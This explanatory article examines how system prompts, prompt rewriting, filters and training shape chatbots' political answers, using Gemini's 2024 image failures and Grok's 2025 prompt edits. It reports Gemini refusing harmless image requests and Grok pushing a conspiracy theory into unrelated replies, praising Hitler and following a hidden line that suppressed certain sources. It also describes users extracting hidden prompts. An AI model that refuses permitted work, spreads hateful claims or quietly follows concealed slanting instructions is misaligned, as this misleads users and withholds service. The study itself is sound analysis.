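# System prompts and state content rules as visible sources of chatbot political stance

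## Where a chatbot's political answers come from

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok is a product that runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots' answers to political questions often favor one side. A chatbot's political stance is the position its answers take on a contested political question, and a refusal to answer also counts as a stance. The stance can come from the documents on which the developer trained the model, from later training on human preferences, or from an explicit policy of the developer or a government. Outsiders usually see only the answer. In a few cases, though, the instruction or rule is public, or the developer has admitted to it, so outsiders can see how an explicit policy affects the answers.

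### From question to answer

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes the example question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" OpenAI wants the model to present arguments for the increase, based on revenue and fairness, and against it, based on lost investment and capital flight, and to let the user decide. Several steps lie between the user's question and the displayed answer, and a developer or a government can apply a policy at each.

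The product first adds a system prompt, text that the developer or deployer places before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. Most users never see it. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) stress in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that an operator can easily edit this text and that the new version applies at once, without retraining. One line can change a political answer. When a user asks OpenAI's model whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved default is to offer competing views. If a developer has instructed the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the approved reply begins with "No" and argues the case against. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction.

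Some products then automatically rewrite the user's request before it reaches the model that produces the output. This prompt rewriting is common in image generators, where it expands a few typed words into a long description. A rewriting rule could turn the tax question into "Explain the arguments for and against higher taxes on the wealthy", and the model would answer that instead of the user's original question.

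The product may also search the web and add extracts from news articles to the user's question. A policy can shape this step through the list of permitted sites or the ranking of results, but the model also tends to favour some sources over others. In an experiment from *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), models had to choose one of three articles on the same event, from a left, a centre and a right outlet, and explain the choice. Most models consistently preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. Instructing them to avoid bias had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference, so a neutral system prompt may not remove a slant at this step.

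Then the model writes. What it makes of the assembled text depends on its weights, the numbers inside a model that training sets and that stay fixed while it answers. The assembled text can include what the product remembers about the user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers fed ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters through its custom instructions and memory, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers shifted with the politics that ChatGPT had inferred. (With no such statements, they most resembled the answers for left-leaning users.)

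Finally, a filter may block the answer or replace it with a stock refusal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions monitoring and policy enforcement among the product layers outside the model, though only in general terms. Such a filter changes neither the weights nor the system prompt, so one website can show an answer that another blocks, even when both use the same model.

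Each of these routes is a policy channel, a way for an explicit decision by a developer or government to change a chatbot's answers. Required training is another policy channel, and it is the hardest to see from outside.

### Why system text outranks the user

A system prompt would be of little use if any user could cancel it. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the texts that reach the model. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) put the system message first, the user's messages second, instructions inside images or audio third, and text from tools such as web search last. OpenAI's current scheme has more levels. Root rules bind everyone; below them come system messages from OpenAI itself, then messages from the developer of an application, then the user, then guidelines that mere context can override. Retrieved web pages carry no authority at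 all. (What people loosely call the system prompt covers both OpenAI's system messages and the developer's.)

On the tax question, the model should therefore stay neutral if the system prompt requires neutrality, even if the user demands that it take a side. If a retrieved page contains the command "tell the reader that taxation is theft", the model should ignore the command, although the page's facts and framing can still influence the answer. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) defines system-level instructions as persisting across conversations, so one sentence in a system prompt can reach every user of the product.

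Models learn in training to rank system instructions above user instructions, and they do so imperfectly. *The Instruction Hierarchy* compared two ways of teaching this ranking and found that training on examples made models much more robust than stating the ranking in a system message. In a test in *IHEval* (2025), a written reminder of the ranking also brought no noticeable improvement. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested the effect of separating system and user text by itself, using conflicting constraints in the two messages, and its subtitle refers to "the failure of instruction hierarchies". Those results concern models that are now old, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still describes cases in which a model gives the user's request too much weight and doesn't follow the system constraint. A published instruction is therefore good evidence of what the developer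 wanted, but its effect on the answers has to be measured.

### Three sources, one slant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. If those documents lean left or right, the model may too. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three open models and found between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents, depending on the dataset. Across eight policy issues, the stances of the documents and the models had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is the maximum. Eight issues is a small sample, and Ceron and colleagues warn that a correlation does not establish that the data caused the models' stances.

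In an experiment reported in *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues gave an open model, Llama 2, additional pretraining on news that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 examples, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. So training documents alone can shift a model's political stance, at least in a small model that had seen little Chinese before.

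Preference tuning comes later and rewards answers that human raters or other models prefer, or that follow written guidelines. It is part of post-training, which covers everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven small open models, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a series of invented disputes. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China. Afterwards it favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to 1. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region, though only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Bladon and Bent cannot rule out that the earlier versions had leanings that a forced choice between two letters failed to reveal.

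Ceron and colleagues found the stance already in place after pretraining, while Bladon and Bent found that it arrived afterwards. But the first team asked about domestic policy and the second about disputes between states, in mostly different models, and the relative influence of pretraining and post-training may well vary by topic. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) supports this possibility. It found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, had a small or moderate effect on answers to most political questions and reversed the direction of answers to a few, such as one on stay-at-home parenting.

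Explicit policy is the third source. If a chatbot answers the tax question with three paragraphs in favour and one line against, the training documents may have contained more arguments for the tax than against it. Raters may have preferred answers that sounded compassionate. The system prompt may have included an instruction to show concern about inequality, or the search step may have returned three articles in favour. The reader sees the same answer in every case. Neumann and colleagues warn that users can mistake the effects of a system prompt for the model's nature.

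The sources also overlap, because preference tuning often follows written guidelines. OpenAI trains its models towards the *Model Spec*, so its explicit policy on how to answer the tax question ends up partly in the weights, where nobody can read it as text. Even a published guideline doesn't establish what caused a given answer, since OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the document or teach something that contradicts it.

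### How to score a stance

Any claim that a policy moved a chatbot's answers needs a way of turning prose into numbers. Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, among them one that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. The model agrees or disagrees, and its stance on a policy p is the average

stance(p) = (1/n) × Σ aⱼ rⱼ

over the n statements that bear on p and that the model answered. Here rⱼ is the response to statement j, from −1 (disagree) to 1 (agree), and aⱼ is 1 if agreement supports the policy and −1 if agreement opposes it. A result near 1 or −1 means a consistent stance, and a result near 0 means that the model wavers. Because models are sensitive to wording and give different answers on different tries, the team put each statement in 6 versions under 12 instructions and repeated everything 30 times, which makes 2,160 answers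 per statement.

Agreement with a slogan is a long way from an ordinary conversation. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) therefore uses about 500 open questions on 100 topics, with wordings from charged liberal to charged conservative. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- voicing political opinions as its own
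- covering one side only
- refusing without good reason

This scale measures how biased an answer is but not in which direction, so a chatbot could shift from left to right and keep the same score.

Other researchers compare answers in pairs. Waight and colleagues asked nine assistants which of two unlabelled answers was more favourable to the Chinese government, and the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language prompt over the answer to the English version 75.3% of the time. Such results depend heavily on the judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer had not engaged with the request. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall instead asked users how slanted the answers looked to them, and they overwhelmingly perceived some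 of the most popular models as left-leaning.

If a chatbot stops answering the questions on which it used to lean left, its average stance moves right even though its remaining answers have not changed. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) therefore separates refusal from position. Any average stance should be reported with the refusal rate, the share of questions that the model declines to answer.

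### Isolating the effect of an edit

Write the measured stance as S(W, P), where W stands for the weights and P for the system prompt. If a developer replaces prompt P0 with prompt P1, the effect of the edit is

S(W, P1) − S(W, P0).

An observer can measure this difference only if W, the search settings and the questions stay fixed. The language of the questions, the user's stored profile and any filter must also stay fixed, since each can change the answers by itself.

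Suppose a chatbot's political stance is scored from −1 (left) to 1 (right). On the same day, its developer edits the system prompt and replaces the old weights, W0, with updated weights, W1.

| Invented scores | Old prompt P0 | New prompt P1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights W0 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| New weights W1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The chatbot scores −0.20 on Monday and 0.10 on Wednesday, a shift of 0.30 to the right. The model update caused most of that shift. The prompt edit moves the score right by 0.08 with the old weights and 0.05 with the new ones, because the same sentence can affect different models differently. Someone who has only Monday's and Wednesday's scores can't separate the two effects, and may attribute the whole shift to the new prompt.

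The remedy is a replay test, in which the tester runs one model under different past system prompts and compares its answers to the same questions. If the new prompt differs from the old in several lines, the tester can then run an ablation, removing one line at a time to find which of them causes the change. Both methods require the text of the prompts and access to a model that has not changed in the meantime. They also measure only what the prompt adds. A policy that the model learned in training affects its answers under both prompts, so it does not appear in the difference between them. A small effect from a prompt edit therefore does not show that the developer has no political policy.

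Three visible cases differ in how much of this an outsider can do. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones, which were caused by a diversity instruction that applied too broadly. During 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, edited the chatbot's system prompt several times and published the wording, so P0 and P1 were available to anyone. Chinese developers build their models under state content rules, meaning laws, regulations or official standards on what a chatbot must or must not say. These rules can affect the weights as well as the prompt and the filter.

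## Gemini's image generator in 2024: a diversity instruction applied too widely

At the start of February 2024, Google gave its chatbot the ability to generate images, including images of people. The chatbot handled the conversation, and a separate model, Imagen 2, drew the images. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024), the launch came a few days before 8 February, when Google renamed the chatbot from Bard to Gemini. Within about three weeks, Google had switched off images of people, and an executive had admitted that an effort to show a range of people had gone wrong. The admission makes the cause partly visible, but it did not include the wording of any instruction.

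### What users saw

Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that Gemini produced Black men and Asian women in Nazi uniform when users asked for German soldiers of the Second World War. Engadget's own requests for "America's founding fathers" and "Popes throughout the ages" also produced images of people of colour. When Engadget then asked for historically accurate popes, Gemini refused to produce any image. Users could also get a glamour shot of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple, but Gemini refused to produce one of a white couple.

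Conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias, NPR reported in *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (Michigan Public). Google apologised on 21 February for inaccuracies in historical images and paused the generation of all images of people the next day. The pause also covered non-historical images. Gemini would not draw a big crowd in an Associated Press test described in *Google suspends Gemini AI chatbot from generating images of people* (Cheddar).

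These reports are based on screenshots that users chose to post and a few trials by reporters. They show that the fault existed, but not how often it affected requests for historical images.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the company would relaunch the service within weeks, but it took six months. In August 2024 Google's *New in Gemini* announced that images of people would return with a newer image model, Imagen 3, first for paying subscribers and in English. Gemini would still not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, or any pictures of minors. In October free users could generate images with Imagen 3, but not of people, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). 9to5Google later reported that images of people were starting to work in the free version too.

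Google credited the improvement to unspecified technical changes, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). Since Google had also replaced the image model, comparing February's pictures with August's can't isolate the effect of any change to the diversity policy.

### Google's account of the fault

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), on 23 February. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted the feature to work for users all over the world, who may want to see people of more than one ethnicity when they ask for football players or a person walking a dog. But the tuning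 "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as the wartime soldiers. Raghavan added that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

Another cause, he wrote, was that the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, had already written that Google designs its image generation to reflect its global user base and would continue to do so for open-ended requests (Fortune, 2024). Neither man disowned that aim. By their account, Google failed to limit the policy to open-ended requests.

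The explanation of the refusals is weaker. If Gemini had become more cautious about ethnicity in general, it should have refused requests for a Chinese couple about as often as requests for a white one. Something made it more likely to refuse prompts containing "white" than prompts containing "Chinese" or "Jewish", and Raghavan did not identify the cause. Perhaps "white" had appeared mostly in racist requests in the training examples. A written rule or a filter could have had the same effect. Newsday (2024), which carried the Associated Press report, called Google's account a "partial explanation", which seems fair on this point.

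### One request, two mechanisms

If a user types "a German soldier in 1943", a policy of showing a range of people could distort the picture either because the system rewrites the prompt before it reaches the image model or because the policy shaped the model's training.

For prompt rewriting, imagine that the system prompt of the chatbot's language model contains this invented rule: "If the user does not state the ethnicity and gender of a person, add them, and vary them." The request includes neither, since "German" is a nationality. The language model therefore writes several descriptions, such as "a Black man in German army uniform, 1943" and "an Asian woman in German army uniform, 1943". The image model draws each of them correctly, so the mistake is entirely in text that the user never sees. If the developer adds the words "unless the historical setting makes this clear" to the rule,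 the language model should not add an ethnicity or gender to this request.

Training can produce the same error even when the image model receives "a German soldier in 1943" exactly as the user typed it. Suppose the developer had trained the model on captions such as "a soldier" and "a doctor" alongside pictures of many kinds of people, or had rewarded it for producing varied sets of images. The model would learn that soldiers come in every ethnicity and both sexes. If its training data had too few examples to teach it that a date and an army narrow the range, it would apply the general pattern to the German army of 1943. To repair this, the developer would have to assemble historical examples and train the model again, which might alter other pictures as well.

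The difference can be put in symbols. Let x be the user's request, r(x) the rewritten request and W the weights of the image model. Without any diversity policy, the chance of a particular picture is p(picture | x, W). Rewriting changes the text and gives

p(picture | r(x), W),

while training changes the weights to W′ and gives

p(picture | x, W′).

The same picture can result from a rewritten prompt or from the image model's weights, so a user can't tell the cause from the picture alone. An engineer with direct access to the image model could find out by sending it the user's original request, without the chatbot in between. The rewriting step caused the fault if the model then drew historically plausible soldiers, whereas the fault was in the weights if it still drew a diverse range.

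Real products can mix the two. Google could, for instance, have trained the chatbot's language model to write varied descriptions. The policy would then be in the language model's weights and reach the image generator as text.

The invented rule can't explain the refusals. A request for a white couple already includes an ethnicity, so the rule wouldn't add one and the image model should draw the couple. A refusal occurs only if the language model doesn't pass the request on or a filter blocks it. Gemini's two faults may therefore have come from different parts of the product.

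### What OpenAI had already tried

Without correction, image models over-represented some groups. The Google researchers who developed the original Imagen warned in 2022 of "social and cultural exclusion and bias" and decided against a public demonstration, according to WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*. OpenAI released its image models and tried to correct this bias both in training and in the surrounding product.

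The training correction dealt with a bias that OpenAI had accidentally made worse. The company had filtered explicit images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the full set, and describes a technique developed to counteract this. OpenAI later said this happened because the sexual images it had filtered out disproportionately showed women.

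In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique applied "at the system level" when a request described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This is hard to interpret without a starting figure, since a rise from 2% to 24% and one from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold. OpenAI did not disclose how the technique worked, but "system level" suggests a step outside the image model, possibly adding words to the request.

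OpenAI was much more open about DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a product built like Gemini's, in which ChatGPT talks to the user and writes the text that the image model receives. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI responded by changing how ChatGPT rewrote requests, so that it specified more diverse people when the user had not said whom to show. OpenAI also tested a further step in which another language model revised ChatGPT's description. Higher scores in this table mean closer agreement with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and the scores can only be compared with one another.

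| ChatGPT's instructions | No further rewriting | Rewriting by GPT-4 | Rewriting by a specially trained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Revised | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Revising the instructions alone added 3.2 points, while the extra GPT-4 rewriting step alone added 10.8. OpenAI still launched with the revised instructions and left out the extra step, because a second model would have made the product slower and more complicated. The launched product's diversity policy therefore depended largely on a system prompt.

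In October 2023, four months before Gemini's failure, OpenAI also publicly admitted that ChatGPT could go too far in rewriting requests. It sometimes changed details that the user had supplied, added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to things that were not human. OpenAI's internal tests checked whether ChatGPT added race and gender to requests where appropriate. A comparable test at Google would have needed to include requests that should be left unchanged, such as those for popes and wartime soldiers.

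### What Google's "tuning" could mean

None of this proves that Google built its product the same way. The closest thing to direct evidence is Raghavan's use of the word "tuning".

In machine learning, "fine-tuning" normally means further training, which changes the weights. NPR wrote that Google had fine-tuned the image generator, and used "fine-tuning" in a heading, but Raghavan wrote only "tuned" and "tuning", which are looser terms. OpenAI, for example, described its launch version of DALL·E 3 as the result of "just tuning the system prompt", which involves no training. Raghavan's wording could therefore refer to either further training or a change to the system prompt, and isn't evidence for one over the other.

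Raghavan also wrote that Google had tuned the feature, and he described the Gemini app as separate from the company's underlying AI models. Read literally, this places the diversity policy in the product around Imagen 2, where rewriting takes place. But he also wrote that "the model" had become more cautious over time. A model's weights don't change on their own, so Google must have retrained a model or changed the instructions or filters around it. Raghavan did not say which, and he may have used the word "model" loosely in a public apology.

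Users and reporters claimed that Gemini added hidden words for ethnicity or gender to requests before passing them to the image model. Some users also got Gemini to produce what looked like its own instructions. Such additions would be consistent with the pictures and with what OpenAI had documented for DALL·E 3, but the extracted text is weak evidence for any particular wording. A language model asked for its hidden instructions can write plausible ones that no developer gave it, especially if the question suggests the answer. A screenshot may also leave out earlier messages that prompted the reply. The evidence would be considerably stronger if several people had independently extracted the same sentences in fresh conversations, since invented text tends to vary. In his post, Raghavan neither confirmed nor denied that Gemini added words to requests, so the extracted prompts remain unconfirmed.

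The time Google took for the repair also does little to show whether the cause was an instruction or training. Six months seems long for an edit to one rule, which would suggest training, but Raghavan had promised extensive testing before the feature came back, and Google switched to Imagen 3 in the meantime. Having just apologised publicly, the company also had reason to be slow even if the edit itself was quick. *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention*, a 2025 retrospective in The New York Sun, uses the phrase "technical guardrails", which could also mean either mechanism.

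Prompt rewriting is the more likely cause of the historical images, because Google's product had a language model in front of an image model, a competitor had used that arrangement for the same purpose a few months earlier, and Raghavan said the tuning was in the feature. This evidence is circumstantial, and the cause of the refusals is even less certain.

### Why the text answers are a separate matter

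In a memo to staff in the last week of February, Pichai admitted the failure in strong terms but did not explain how it had happened. He wrote that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and that this was completely unacceptable. He promised measures including structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing. He also reminded employees that Google had always sought to give users "helpful, accurate, and unbiased information" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

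By then the criticism had spread to what Gemini wrote. One user had asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, and Gemini answered that it was difficult to say. By the time NPR reported on the exchange, Gemini was giving a different answer, about the millions of people whose deaths Stalin caused. In a letter to Google, available from the Office of Senator Lummis, US senators also distinguished the image outputs from the text outputs, and acknowledged Google's first steps on the images.

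At an event in San Francisco shortly afterwards, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had "definitely messed up" on the images, mostly because it had not tested thoroughly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*, also reported his view that Gemini "leans left in many cases", that the company was not sure why, and that it had not intended this.

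The context shows that the second remark concerned text. In the same appearance, Brin said that "any text model", including ChatGPT and Grok, would produce some things that felt far left if tested deeply enough. The fuller quotation in NDTV's *Messed Up* supports this reading. Right after saying that Google hasn't "fully understood why it leans left in many cases", Brin invited people to try Gemini again. He said that anyone who tried it from the past week onwards should find it at least 80% better on the cases Google had covered. Google had switched off images of people on 22 February and did not bring them back until August, so his audience could only have tried the text answers.

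The image failures and the lean in Gemini's text answers probably had different causes. A text answer about Stalin does not pass through an image model or a rule for describing people in pictures. Deleting the diversity policy for images would not have changed Gemini's answers on taxes or abortion. Google could identify the policy behind the image failures and describe what went wrong, but there was no agreed explanation for the lean observed in the text answers. Brin's remark is therefore not evidence that the image policy made Gemini left-leaning in general, and it does not show why Google adopted that policy.

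### What Congress obtained

Investigators in the US House of Representatives could demand the records that outsiders lacked. The Republican-led Judiciary Committee was already investigating Google when the images appeared, having issued its first subpoenas in February 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent company, later told the committee that it had provided testimony and more than 40 sets of documents, according to PPC Land's *Google reverses censorship policies after congressional probe*.

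The committee returned to AI in 2025. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* describes subpoenas to sixteen companies, including Alphabet, for communications from January 2020 to 20 January 2025 about restricting the inputs, outputs or training data of AI models. The request includes February 2024 and is broad enough to cover both a rewriting rule and a decision to retrain Imagen 2. But the committee was looking for pressure from the Biden administration, and giving documents to a committee does not make them public.

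No known public record from these inquiries establishes the mechanism. That would require Gemini's instructions for image requests as they stood in early February 2024, or an engineering account of what Google had tuned. Such a document may already have been published without being noticed. The final report of the committee's panel on the "weaponization" of government runs to 17,019 pages, most of them transcripts of 99 closed-door interviews and depositions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Weaponization committee releases sprawling 17,000-page final report*.

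## Grok in 2025: what the edited instructions said

Google never published the instruction behind Gemini's pictures, but the wording of Grok's instructions is often known, because users extracted some of them and xAI later published others. xAI, Elon Musk's company, launched Grok in November 2023, and Musk promotes it as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning. People can talk to Grok in an app or on a website, or tag @grok under a post on X, the social network xAI now owns, to get a short public reply. The assistant in the app and on the website has a separate prompt from the bot on X, so an edit to one need not affect the other.

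### February: an instruction about sources

Musk introduced Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Within days, users were sharing screenshots in which it said that he and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder in charge of engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI patched it. Grok had also been telling users that the two men spread misinformation. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, a patch against those answers followed two days after the death penalty patch.

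The new line read "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." MacRumors (2025) reproduces a 23 February post in which an X user published the line and located it in the part of the prompt that returns search results. Other users had found it through Grok's "Think" setting, which displays the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) reports that they asked "Who is the biggest misinformation spreader?" and read in the reasoning that Grok had explicit instructions not to mention Trump or Musk.

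The line contained no opinion about either man. If a search returned five articles on misinformation and two accused Musk of spreading it, Grok was supposed to answer from the other three. Every sentence of its answer could be true and well sourced, and a reader who saw only the answer would have had little reason to suspect an instruction. If Grok had not displayed its reasoning, the line might have stayed in the prompt much longer.

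Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had made the change without asking anyone. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) quotes Babuschkin's assurance that "Elon was not involved at any point" and that xAI reverted the line as soon as users pointed it out. AI News' *Grok 3 Briefly Censored Mentions of Trump and Musk, xAI Reverses Change* reports that the technology site TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour once, and that Grok was naming Trump again by the morning of Sunday 23 February. Nobody has published when the line was added, but Grok 3 had been out for less than a week. When Fortune put similar questions to Grok after the reversal, it replied that Musk did amplify disinformation, so the line had suppressed an answer that the model was still inclined to give.

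Babuschkin said he was glad that xAI kept its prompts open. The Decoder (2025) points out that the same prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was to keep the text from slipping into replies by accident. Still, his confirmation makes this wording much more reliable than the prompts users extracted from Gemini.

### 14 May: an instruction that applied to every question

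On 13 May Musk shared a video of white crosses along a South African road. The user who had posted it claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When people asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race who had been killed, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide*.

The next day, the bot on X began to bring up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes the bot's response to a question about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, which discussed farm murders and an anti-apartheid song. Other users got similar replies to questions about a video of a cat drinking water.

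xAI responded late on Thursday 15 May. In the statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, the company said that at about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, Pacific time, there had been an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around xAI's review process. xAI named nobody and did not quote the line. Gizmodo suspected Musk but admitted that it had no proof.

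404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) says the episode lasted "a few hours", and Platformer reports that someone then deleted many of the replies. The instruction may have been in place for longer, since xAI gave a start time but no end time.

The only public wording of the edited instructions came from Grok itself. Asked about its behaviour, it said that its prompt required it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* rightly treats this account as unreliable, because a language model can invent instructions. The replies did ignore the question, which fits the second part of the account well. The first part fits badly, because the Scherzer reply called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described it as "imagined". The real instruction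 may have been milder than Grok's version, or Grok may have followed the instruction on what to talk about while its training kept it from fully endorsing the conclusion. Without the text, there is no way to choose between these explanations.

xAI also blamed the change for a reply from the same week in which Grok said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered around six million Jews. That is hard to square with an instruction to give "a specific response on a political topic". Either the edit was broader than xAI had admitted, or its effects spread to a subject that it did not mention, or xAI was using one known fault to explain another.

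The lasting result was that xAI published the prompts. The company promised extra checks on prompt changes, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and record every change. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the first published text described Grok as "extremely skeptical". Distrust of the press was already official policy before the July edits, since the May prompt also instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

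Each change to the repository is a commit, a dated record of the lines added and removed. Outsiders could compare versions of a prompt, but only from mid-May onwards and only for text that xAI chose to publish. An autumn 2025 copy of xAI's GitHub page shows the prompts were last updated on 2 September.

### Early July: biased media and "politically incorrect" claims

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had recently been more common than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". He promised a new version and asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", but did not explain how.

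xAI added several lines to the published prompt on Sunday 6 July at 7:01 pm Eastern time. The most important told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they were well substantiated. Another told it not to mention these instructions unless a user asked directly. Quiroz-Gutierrez dates the change to Monday, on the word of Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI. Sunday is better supported, because *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* gives the time to the minute and the New York Times also used 6 July in its later analysis.

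xAI had published the lines itself, and they matched what Musk had been asking for in public. This time the company did not disown the change or blame an employee.

Users soon accused Grok of moving to the right. In one reply it said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and spoke of "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for government. The new lines can't explain all such answers, because some came before the edit. Between Musk's announcement on Friday and the edit on Sunday evening, Grok had already claimed that Jewish executives dominate the big Hollywood studios and influence their films with progressive ideas. The Project 2025 answer may also predate the edit, since *Did You Try ‘Improved’ Grok?* (Amin, 2025) mentions both subjects in a headline published less than four hours after it.

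Grok's slant was not consistent that weekend. On Saturday it also said that Trump's and Musk's cuts to the weather services had contributed to deaths in the Texas floods. The Hollywood replies could have come from the earlier prompt, an unannounced change on Friday or the model's training, but not from the lines added on 6 July.

### The posts of 8 July and the week of repairs

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, traces part of this to an account using the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, which had called the children killed in the floods "future fascists". Grok replied that people with such surnames keep turning up in extreme left-wing activism, and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure would deal best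 with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and it recommended camps when asked to explain.

At around 6 pm Eastern time, Grok called its posts an unacceptable error "from an earlier model iteration", and an hour later it wrote that xAI was removing them. xAI suspended the bot's replies that evening. The next day, Musk attributed the posts to Grok having been "too compliant to user prompts".

Over the following week, xAI rewrote the published prompts several times. Neumann and colleagues reproduce the relevant commits for the "Ask Grok" function, which the table lists after the 6 July edit.

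| July 2025 | Change to the published text |
|---|---|
| 6 July | Adds the lines on biased media and "politically incorrect" claims |
| 9 July, commit c5de4a1 | Deletes the line on "politically incorrect" claims |
| 12 July, commit 82a9ce7 | Adds "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated" |
| 15 July, commit e6157db8 | Deletes lines on dry humour and vulgarity, including "You never parrot the crap from context"; adds a line requiring independent analysis |

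Press accounts differ slightly from these dates. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* places the first deletion late on Tuesday 8 July. Late evening in the United States is already the next day in Germany, where Neumann is based, so both dates probably refer to one edit. The time difference may also explain why the New York Times gives 11 July for a new prompt telling Grok not to blindly trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* also says that on 15 July xAI brought back a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers, although the "Ask Grok" text had allowed them since the 12th. The repository holds separate files for several products, and the newspaper may have followed a different file.

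The permission was thus missing from the "Ask Grok" prompt for about three days, but it was never absent from all of xAI's products at once. While it was gone from Grok 3's prompt, a similar permission was in the prompt for Grok 4, which xAI released on the night of 9 July. In a version published after its apology, xAI made the condition stricter and asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

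### xAI's account of 12 July

Most observers had blamed the lines of 6 July. Simon Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, a collection of posts by an independent AI researcher, called them his "best guess" on 10 July. Two days later xAI gave a different explanation. (Some reports date the statement to late on Friday 11 July.)

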